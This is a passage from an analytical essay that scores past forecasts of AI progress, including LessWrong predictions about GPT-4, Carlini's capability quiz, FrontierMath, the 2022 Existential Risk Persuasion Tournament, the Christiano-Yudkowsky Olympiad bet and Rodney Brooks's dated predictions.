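Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and another of the challenge's designers, now agree with Hofstadter. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) had already concluded that the successful systems could resolve pronouns in short passages but had not shown common sense. So a forecaster who says that no program will pass a test because it requires understanding is claiming both that machines will lack understanding for some time and that no program can pass without it. The second claim turned out to be false for Winograd schemas, so the forecast would have failed even if the first was true.

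The forecast about the dishwasher is harder to score. Yudkowsky reported no outcome, and the panellist did not say whose kitchen the robot would work in, what dishes it would handle or how many attempts it would have. Without those details, it is unclear whether one carefully staged demonstration would count as a success.

### What GPT-4 would be unable to do

Users of LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed, later asked each other a similar question about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. They discussed it in 2021, in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, and again in August 2022, in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*.

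The 2021 forecasts are difficult to grade because of the discussion's definition of GPT-4. The model had to appear before the end of 2022 and have at least ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as its predecessor, GPT-3. GPT-4 appeared three months too late, and OpenAI did not disclose its size, so on a strict reading the forecasts never applied to it. Even if the definition is read loosely enough to include GPT-4, the discussion contains no tests of the finished model. For example, one user was 95% confident that GPT-4 would not win half its games against a Go program of middling amateur strength, but nobody reported a match.

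The 2022 forecasts are more useful because people later tested them. The tests were informal, often a single prompt to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which reportedly ran on a version of GPT-4. The table shows ten of the clearer answers, with odds converted to percentages.

| GPT-4 will not be able to … | Stated confidence | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| learn an unfamiliar board game as complex as chess from a text explanation and play as well as an average human beginner | 90% | Not tested; GPT-4 did badly at simpler games |
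| explain, with a reason that is not obvious, how chess would change if pawns could advance up to six squares on their first move | 70% | Probably failed: Bing Chat said that pawns would promote more easily, and drew out consequences |
| reverse a short string of text | 65% | Failed; the forecaster conceded |
| give today's date | 90%, then 80% | Failed; the forecaster conceded |
| recognise pictures made of text characters | 85% | Mostly held: roughly 20% success, on the simplest pictures |
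| write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Held, in the forecaster's own judgement |
| multiply five-digit numbers | None | Mixed: wrong when asked to work step by step, right after three detailed prompts |
| count how often a word appears in a sentence, except perhaps when the count is below ten | Over 60% | Not tested: the count in the trial was five |
| take up an odd detail (a café "entirely full of bees") when continuing a list of reviews | None | Mostly failed: three of the next four reviews mentioned bees |
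| run on a home gaming computer with less than a second's delay | Over 99% | Held: OpenAI did not release the model for home use |

Six of these forecasts have both a stated confidence and a reasonably clear result. The average confidence was about 82%, so about five should have held, but only three did. Their average Brier score, using the original 90% for the date, is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But the result depends heavily on the pawn question. If a stricter judge rejected Bing Chat's explanation, four of the six would have held and the score would be 0.23.

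These numbers are only weak evidence of overconfidence. If the six forecasts were independent and well calibrated, three or more would fail about 7% of the time. The ten answers are also not a random sample, because users posted the forecasts they found interesting and testers mostly chose those that took a minute to check. Success and failure were not equally easy to show. One correct reversal makes the forecast that GPT-4 couldn't reverse text look wrong, but showing that it writes limericks *reliably* requires reading many of them.

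About seven of the roughly 26 separate answers in the 2022 discussion are too vague to grade. One user predicted that GPT-4 would not write "semi-convincingly" from the viewpoint of a non-mainstream ideology or philosophy, and another user asked which philosophies counted as mainstream. Another answer was that GPT-4 would not describe a baseball game in a way that showed it knew the rules. Several other answers were clear enough to test, but nobody posted a result. Some of the 2021 answers were too easy to get right. One user listed tasks, such as factoring numbers, that GPT-4 would do for some inputs but not others, but any computer program will fail to factor numbers that are large enough.

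Even the clear forecasts left room for argument about what "GPT-4" meant. The user who gave 90% to the forecast about the date lowered that to 80% when someone pointed out that Google's LaMDA, an earlier language model, could already look things up. The forecast failed because OpenAI then included the date in the text the model receives before a conversation. The forecaster had misjudged what the company would do with its product, so the failure is not evidence about what the model had learned. The person who made the multiplication forecast avoided this problem by excluding any version of GPT-4 that could run a program to get the answer.

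People also stretched the terms in the other direction. After Meta's much smaller model LLaMA 7B appeared, a commenter suggested that even the 99% forecast about home computers might have failed, but that forecast was about GPT-4.

One user described the difficulty with the original question. The more certain someone is that GPT-4 can't do a task, the more surprised they will be if it does, so they can't be very confident that it will fail at a truly unimpressive one. For that reason, this user liked the multiplication answer best, and gave GPT-4 only about a 50% chance of failing at it.

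The 90% forecast about an unfamiliar board game is probably the most interesting in the discussion. Another user said that a model able to learn any game with chess-like rules from text and pictures, without special engineering, would count as AGI. Nobody ran the full test on GPT-4, but informal trials suggest the forecaster was right. GPT-4 played the word game Wordle poorly. It also got the winning strategy wrong for a game in which players remove pebbles from a grid of four squares.

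By March 2025, the answer for newer models was less clear. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, lists several limits that people might believe language models could never overcome. The first is that they can't generalise from little data, and so could never learn a new board game just by reading the rules. Carlini thought this was already partly wrong, because OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles from the ARC-AGI test after seeing fewer than four examples of each, though at great expense. Solving such puzzles is different from playing a whole game against an opponent. A later model that learned the game would not make the 2022 forecast wrong, since it was only about GPT-4, but it would disprove the same claim about language models in general.

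### Morse code and the order in which abilities arrive

Most people who answered these questions looked for tasks that are easy for humans but that GPT-3 could not do. In *gpt-4 prediction*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes being tempted to answer the LessWrong question the same way, with "Morse code", then deciding against it. In late 2022, GPT-3 could translate between many languages but could not understand Morse code, and neither could the newer ChatGPT.

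Morse code seemed a safe choice because no earlier GPT model had managed it and because the task is unimpressive. A person with a printed chart could decode a message in a few minutes. But nostalgebraist expected models to learn it at some size, and had no reason to think that size was larger than GPT-4's. The failures of smaller models showed that the threshold was above GPT-3, but not how far above.

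How hard a task is for people doesn't help much in estimating that distance. GPT-3 had to be larger to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator, although people learn to add long before they could learn to translate between a dozen languages. How hard a task is for a model depends partly on what its training text contains and how its developers encode that text. One user in the 2021 discussion explained that GPT-2's encoding turns many whole numbers into single units, with 907 such units for numbers up to 10,000. The model therefore often doesn't receive the separate digits that a schoolchild would use to multiply. This makes multiplying large numbers harder for the model than a person might expect, and a change in the encoding could make it easier without making the model more intelligent.

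Even people who understood such obstacles had trouble predicting when models would overcome them. In 2021, another user used GPT-3's scores on smaller sums to estimate how large a model would need to be to multiply five-digit numbers. The estimate was about 400 trillion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, and the user concluded that GPT-4 would not be accurate enough. The user had a better argument than "it looks hard", but assumed that only size would change. A further comment pointed out that developers could easily generate correct multiplications to train a model on.

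Research on many tasks at once did little more to help the blogger nostalgebraist make specific predictions about GPT-4. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, performance rose smoothly with model size on some tasks, stayed at zero and then jumped on others, and did not change at all on still others. A model's success could also depend on irrelevant details of wording. Nostalgebraist concluded that specific predictions about GPT-4 were a form of gambling, and that a lucky guesser would get undeserved credit.

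That is a good reason not to admire someone for one correct guess, but the exercise can still be useful. If many people had listed tasks that GPT-3 failed at and given a probability for each, the results would have shown how often the next model succeeds at such tasks. A forecaster could then use that rate for Morse code without knowing anything about how models learn it.

Nostalgebraist made one negative forecast, that GPT-4 would not be very useful. For at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds of work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts. The blogger admitted that this was imprecise but suggested checking it against OpenAI's expectation that its revenue would grow dramatically in 2023 and especially in 2024, since exactly one of the two predictions would turn out right. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024, according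 to the 2026 Sherwood News article *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, so the forecast failed by the blogger's own check. Part of the reasoning was that companies did not know how to apply language models. That may well have been true in 2022, but it did not mean they would need more than a year or two to learn.

### Carlini's quiz

The LessWrong discussions are too small and too selective to measure calibration well. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is closer to a proper test. Players see a series of questions and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4, as it was at launch, will answer each correctly. The first question is the capital of France, and later ones include integration by parts, crossword clues and choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe. Because GPT-4 had already answered, players learn at once how well they did. They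 are estimating what an existing system can do, so the quiz tests their understanding of the technology without also requiring them to predict its progress.

The quiz grades players' forecasts of GPT-4's abilities with the logarithmic score, in which lower is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.69. A copy of the pooled results gives the average score on each of 28 questions. The average over all of them is 1.40, about twice as bad as answering 50% throughout and equivalent to always giving the correct outcome a probability of 25%. Players beat 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France and integration by parts. They did much worse on the best move in tic-tac-toe, with a score of 2.22.

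The pooled answers therefore show strong overconfidence, but not necessarily among most players. A few extreme errors can dominate an average of logarithmic scores, since the worst possible score on a question is 6.91. If a fifth of the players scored 6.91 and everyone else scored perfectly, the average would be 1.38. Carlini also invited people to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses of GPT-4. If he chose his own questions in the same way, players would make more errors on them than on typical tasks.

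The averages also do not show whether people overestimated or underestimated GPT-4. A player who is sure that it will fail and a player who is sure that it will succeed get equally bad scores when they are wrong. The quiz is good evidence that people should be less certain about what a language model can do, but not that they underestimate language models.

Carlini found overconfidence again when he asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 for *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025). He asked for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the truth. One question was what percentage of participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers could have made sure they were right by answering "between 0 and 100%", but they gave ranges so narrow, and so different from each other, that at most half can be right whatever happens. Carlini could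 therefore detect the overconfidence two years before the deadline. He saw it both in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought language models would never be useful.

He had been overconfident himself. In talks between about 2018 and 2021, he treated language models as research toys with no general practical use. He thought it obvious that a system trained to predict the next word would not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In his 2025 essay, he says that researchers who study language models have a poor record of predicting what the models could never do. In several cases, an existing model could already do the supposedly impossible task.

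Carlini thinks people mistake an assumption for a law of nature. Physics prevents even the best-built hot-air balloon from reaching the moon, but no comparable law limits language models. He still expects something to stop their rapid improvement eventually, and admits he does not know what. Progress can also end for reasons that have little to do with what is possible. In the 1960s, someone extrapolating from the American space programme might have expected a moon base within a few years. A sceptic would have been right to doubt it, because the government cut the programme's share of its spending.

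Carlini offered to write a paper with any sceptic who could supply a set of problems that people find trivial but that the sceptic believed no model would solve in the near future. They would publish the problems, then wait a year or two. Carlini gave a 70% chance that the models would succeed. Publishing the problems in advance would avoid most of the arguments that followed the GPT-4 forecasts, since nobody could change the task after seeing the result.

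### FrontierMath

In November 2024, mathematicians made a forecast about a fixed set of problems, though almost no human could solve these. The research organisation Epoch AI had commissioned them for FrontierMath, a test of unpublished mathematics questions with answers that a computer can check. The models of the time solved fewer than 2%. After Epoch showed him research-level problems, Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, said he expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years.

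Tao's forecast did not cover Tier 4, the part of FrontierMath that later attracted most attention. Epoch added this set of 50 still harder problems in July 2025, the month AI systems reached gold-medal marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best score on Tier 4 at its launch was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese technology news site QbitAI. By the time that article appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer hard enough to tell the best models apart.

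Corrections to the benchmark make the two scores harder to compare. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems instead of 50, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Before the update, a model could have lost marks for a correct solution if the official answer was wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, so the errors explain very little of why the earlier score was only 5%.

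Tao gave no probability, and "several years at least" has no exact deadline. Epoch declared the harder tier saturated less than two years after he spoke. Unless the problems he saw were unusually hard for AI, his forecast was wrong under any ordinary meaning of "several".

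## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided the main weaknesses of the forecasts about FrontierMath and GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute set the questions, asked for numerical answers, and later scored both the events that happened and those that did not. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and participants made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

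### The participants and their incentives

The tournament was mainly about catastrophes that AI, nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change might cause. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters hold particular views about the distant future. Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers, said in the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting Persuasion Tournament*, that some thoughtful sceptics had dismissed such subjects as "inherently indeterminate".

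About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts. The Institute's own posts give different splits. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams is probably right, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

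The superforecasters had earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within two years. The organisers found the experts through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that study existential risk, so the experts were not a representative sample of their fields. According to the full report, as quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many members of that movement worry about AI.

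Few of the experts specialised in AI. According to Hadshar, only five AI specialists answered a question about AGI and nine answered one about the date of "advanced AI". Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The domain experts' figures on AI may therefore come from a handful of people.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Finally, the organisers merged the teams, and everyone could revise again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

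The organisers could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly guessing what other participants will forecast. They also paid for arguments that persuaded others and for accuracy on questions that would resolve sooner. Reciprocal scoring could reward someone for repeating everyone else's mistake, but this is less of a worry for near-term questions, where the organisers could pay for accuracy itself.

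### Four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Other accounts mention 59 questions, probably because many questions asked about several years. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
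|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

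For the first three questions, participants forecast the best AI system's score by spreading their probability over many possible scores. Any exact score would have a tiny probability, so the percentages make sense only as the probability of a range, presumably the score that AI reached or higher. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 60, a 25% chance of at least 70 and a 10% chance of at least 80. If the best system scores 80, then on this reading she gave the outcome a 10% probability.

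Nobody chose the thresholds for these percentages beforehand. Each threshold is the actual score, which the result always meets, so it would be unfair to calculate a Brier score as if the superforecasters had given 9.3% to an event that someone had named in 2022. It is fairer to compare both groups with a well-calibrated forecaster, who should see results in the top tenth of her forecast distribution one time in ten and in the top quarter one time in four. Over many questions, her percentages should average 50%, and both groups' averages were far below that.

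The low percentages also do not mean that the groups disagreed about the most likely scores, because two people can expect the same score while one leaves much more room for a surprise. Astral Codex Ten quotes the tournament report as finding little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for 2030 on the same three tests.

### The gold-medal question

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems over two days. Participants in the tournament forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal, so the superforecasters' 2.3% is best read as the probability they gave to this happening by the end of 2025. On that reading, they were almost 98% confident that no AI would win gold by then.

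Just before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Google and OpenAI then announced that experimental language models had each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The Institute accepted this as the outcome.

Another question about the same feat had a different result because it was limited to open-source AI. Metaculus users have been forecasting *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) since March 2021. The question was still open after the July 2025 announcements, with an estimated date in August 2026. A forecaster sure that no open-source AI would win gold by mid-2025 could have been right even though the superforecasters were wrong.

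The choice of problems also helped the AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any a system had solved. With one more very hard problem, the same models might have missed gold. This is a reason not to treat the result as a sudden jump in ability, but it does little to excuse a forecast of 2.3%, because forecasters knew that difficulty varies from year to year and should have allowed for a favourable set of problems.

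### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already estimated the chance of the same feat by the same deadline. They were looking for events on which their views of AI progress led to different predictions. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano put that chance at 8%, and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 at 4%. He published the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022).

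The terms addressed several possible ambiguities in the forecast. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under time limits. The rule for identifying the hardest problem used each problem's position on the paper and its branch of mathematics. Yudkowsky left out an existing AI competition's requirement that the program be open source, because it could make the answer "no" even if the ability existed.

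Christiano had attended the Olympiad in 2008, and he revised his figures after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He thought the hardest problems, especially those that need an improvised idea, would be very difficult for machines. But gold sometimes requires only four correct answers, some problems suit brute-force computation, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set of problems. He therefore estimated that an AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem. He called the forecast a test of "a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate.

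A commenter who had served on the jury of another mathematics contest thought 8% was too low. The commenter argued that a program could probably already solve most Olympiad geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra, which was worth 14 points on a paper with two geometry problems. The commenter also gave more than a 50% chance that AI could solve an easy combinatorics problem by 2024. The program would then need to solve only one or two medium-difficulty algebra or number theory problems for a chance at gold. Christiano found much of this plausible but expected that in most years some of the problems needed for gold would still be too hard for AI.

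The two men set the end of 2025 as the deadline in advance, so their forecasts can be scored as ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, with lower scores being better. The same deadline can be used to score the tournament groups, although the conditions they forecast differed slightly.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
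| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 1.83 |

All four thought gold was unlikely, including Yudkowsky, who did best with 16%. Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem did better in 2025, since neither winning system solved the problem that Epoch AI considered far harder than the rest.

Christiano also wrote down in advance how much the result should count. Gold was twice as probable under Yudkowsky's forecast, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If it did not happen, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 divided by 0.84). A commenter objected that doubling anyone's weight was far too much when neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. But he said losing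 would be general evidence that his error bars were too narrow and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

Some people were much less confident than any of the four. One commenter on Christiano's post gave a 30% chance, based on intuition. Another bet on the question at Manifold, a site where users trade with play money, and moved the price from 58% down to 40%. The price is weak evidence of what a crowd believed, because one person could move it that far, but a forecast of 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.36.

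Traders later had much better information. By July 2024, as Manifold users pointed out, Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level. Even after that news, the price on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was at one point only 45%. It rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved "yes" with Christiano's confirmation. So even people who followed the subject closely could be unsure whether AI would win gold after it had reached silver-medal level.

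### How much four related surprises can prove

A calibrated forecaster will sometimes see AI do better than expected on four questions in a row. If the four results were independent, the chance that her percentages, written as fractions, would add up to *s* or less would be *s*⁴/24, for *s* no greater than 1. The superforecasters' percentages add up to 0.389, which gives a chance of about 0.1%, and the domain experts' add up to 0.985, which gives about 4%. Assuming independence, the results would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' calibration and moderate evidence against the experts'.

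But similar language models took all four tests, so a general improvement in those models would raise every score. At the other extreme, if a single hidden factor determined all four results, they would count as only one. The chance of a percentage as low as the group's average would then be about 10% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, neither of which is remarkable. The right figures lie somewhere between these extremes. Both calculations count only unexpectedly fast progress, so anyone who would have been equally surprised by slow progress would need to double the probabilities.

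The gold-medal question has another weakness as evidence about the whole tournament. It asked when the event would happen, so it was resolved by 2025 only because the event happened early. A similar question about "advanced AI", for which superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, was still open. Because of this timing problem, cautious forecasters look somewhat worse on the resolved questions than they will on the full list. The MATH, MMLU and QuALITY questions had fixed dates, so they do not have this problem.

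The superforecasters also seem to have underestimated training costs. Their median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a separate set of forecasts from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters, whom Steinhardt recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, made the largest errors. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

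Steinhardt's results are only partly new evidence, because they cover the same period, similar models and one of the same tests. They are more useful for showing that the error was avoidable. Metaculus's crowd forecast and Steinhardt's own predictions were the best calibrated, even though those forecasters faced the same uncertainty about language models.

According to McCluskey, many superforecasters in the 2022 tournament suspected that recent AI progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggerated claims, and industries rarely switch quickly from overstating their progress to understating it. Some teams recorded the argument that recent progress had been faster than people predicted. Others replied that this gave the last few years too much weight relative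 to the longer history.

### Where the forecasters expected too much

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. Someone who said in 2022 that neither technology would come close to these forecasts by 2024 would have been right.

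The superforecasters expected less change than the domain experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their errors smaller on hydrogen and carbon capture but larger on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and domain experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

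The Institute also compared participants with the no-change rule, which predicts that a price or test score will stay at its latest figure. Individual participants did not beat this rule or a program that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The nuclear-weapons specialists in Tetlock's study had done better against the no-change rule.

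The rule's success supports negative forecasts in general, but not relying on them for AI. A no-change forecast would have missed all four AI results, since it allows for no improvement. It did well on average because most of the other questions involved little change. Likewise, a forecaster can be badly wrong about AI and make up the lost points by correctly forecasting that many other events will not happen. On the logarithmic score, someone who gave 2.3% to Olympiad gold and to about twenty events that did not happen would do about as well as someone who gave 8.6% to all of them.

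Combining the forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it was more accurate than predicting no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the current trend.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs

The organisers had hoped that early results would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but so far they have not. The Institute found only near-zero, statistically insignificant correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So the superforecasters' errors about MATH and the Olympiad do not by themselves discredit their low estimates of the risk from AI, nor do their good forecasts on other subjects support those estimates.

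Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion during the tournament did not materially change either group's views, despite the incentives to persuade. They suggest that people tend to look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing result soon. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future.

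A later project brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views on the risk from AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. One side put the risk at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Participants then said how their views would change if various events happened by 2030. On average, even the most informative event would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, so their accuracy on near-term milestones could do little to settle it.

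### The expert panel and the 2030 question

The Institute has since set up a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. If so, forecasting before ChatGPT does not fully explain the errors of 2022. The Institute has no obvious reason to belittle its own experts, but its judgement rests on benchmarks and may not apply to slower developments such as the use of AI in business.

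In a 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's experts gave a median 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Straight-line interpolation between the dates in the 2022 tournament gives equivalent medians of about 2049 for experts and 2066 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median seems to have become almost twenty years earlier, while the experts' barely changed. But the two surveys had different participants and defined AGI differently, which may explain some of the shift.

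The tournament's own question about AGI is still open. It asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm that AGI exists.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI domain experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Making Bostrom the only judge gives the question a clear answer, but forecasters are then partly predicting his opinion. He could say AGI has arrived when most researchers disagree, or the reverse.

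The superforecasters' figures imply a chance of this happening of about 0.1% a year until 2030 and about 1% a year between 2030 and 2050. A rising yearly chance is reasonable for a technology that people are working towards. But it is hard to know how literally to take the 1%. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high, because it covers the same years and thirty more.

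Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. In the Institute's survey of the public, people's estimates of the risk of human extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, but nobody tested this in the tournament.

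If Bostrom does not affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, the result will favour the superforecasters' 1% forecast over the domain experts' 9% by a factor of only about 1.09 (99% divided by 91%). If he does, it will favour the domain experts by a factor of nine.

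## Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks grades his own forecasts and gives no probabilities, unlike the participants in the 2022 tournament. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them in public every 1 January until 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

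Brooks formerly directed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He thought the press and the public expected too much too soon. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) blamed this on a tendency to underestimate how long people take to adopt a technology after someone has shown that it works. He summed up in the same post, as quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, that having ideas is easy, turning them into reality is hard, and getting them "deployed at scale is even harder".

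### Earliest dates, latest dates and "not in my lifetime"

In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) reprinted the list and explained how he would grade it. A prediction marked "NET 2028" (no earlier than 2028) is correct if the event has not happened by the end of 2027. "BY 2028" means the event will happen by the end of 2028, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050. Some entries have both an earliest and a latest date. For example, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 but by 2040.

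Brooks colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. He uses a paler blue for events that he correctly said would not happen before a certain year but that still seem remote years later.

The list has 43 entries and 53 dates, since some entries have several. Forty-two of the dates are lower bounds (36 NET and six NIML), so the scorecard mostly tests negative forecasts.

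### The record by 2026

Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had "held up pretty well" after eight years, though he had been a little too optimistic. He found this ironic because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

That summer, Brooks retired the long tables, as he had said in January he would. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) graded seven more dates before they arrived. Six were "no earlier than" dates that he considered safe. The seventh prediction was for weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and he counted it as a miss. He listed 19 predictions as still open, including five marked "not in my lifetime".

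The table covers ten of the entries on AI, robotics and driverless cars. The last column shows the grade an outsider would probably give based on the original wording.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Would an outsider agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Correct | Yes: the service that Waymo opened to the public in October 2020 was in a suburb |
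| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct (early call) | Almost certainly: Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a limited area of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo's service only looks like this | Probably not: most passengers would say it happened in 2024 |
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Correct (early call) | Almost certainly |
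| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployment NET 2028 | Correct (early call on deployment) | Yes on the demonstration, almost certainly on deployment |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | No demonstration yet | Probably, but Brooks excludes small four-legged robots for reasons that are not in the entry |
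| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open | Open |
| Conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not easily fall into recognisable patterns | Lab demonstration NET 2023, deployment "2025" | Too optimistic | Unclear: the entry has no test for "long term" |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct: large language models | No: language models use deep learning |
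| Stories in the popular press that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Not quite, as of January 2020 | The era did not end, but the wording is too loose to grade |

Brooks's clearest successes are his predictions about driverless taxis in 50 cities, robots for elderly care and robots that deliver into the home. Waymo would have to double the number of cities it serves in 2026, as planned, and then increase that number fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong about the 50 cities. In elderly care, he says nobody has given a solid, repeatable demonstration of a robot doing even one of the tasks. Robots do deliver food, but he counts at least three people in every delivery: one who loads the robot, the customer who unloads it and a remote operator who can take over.

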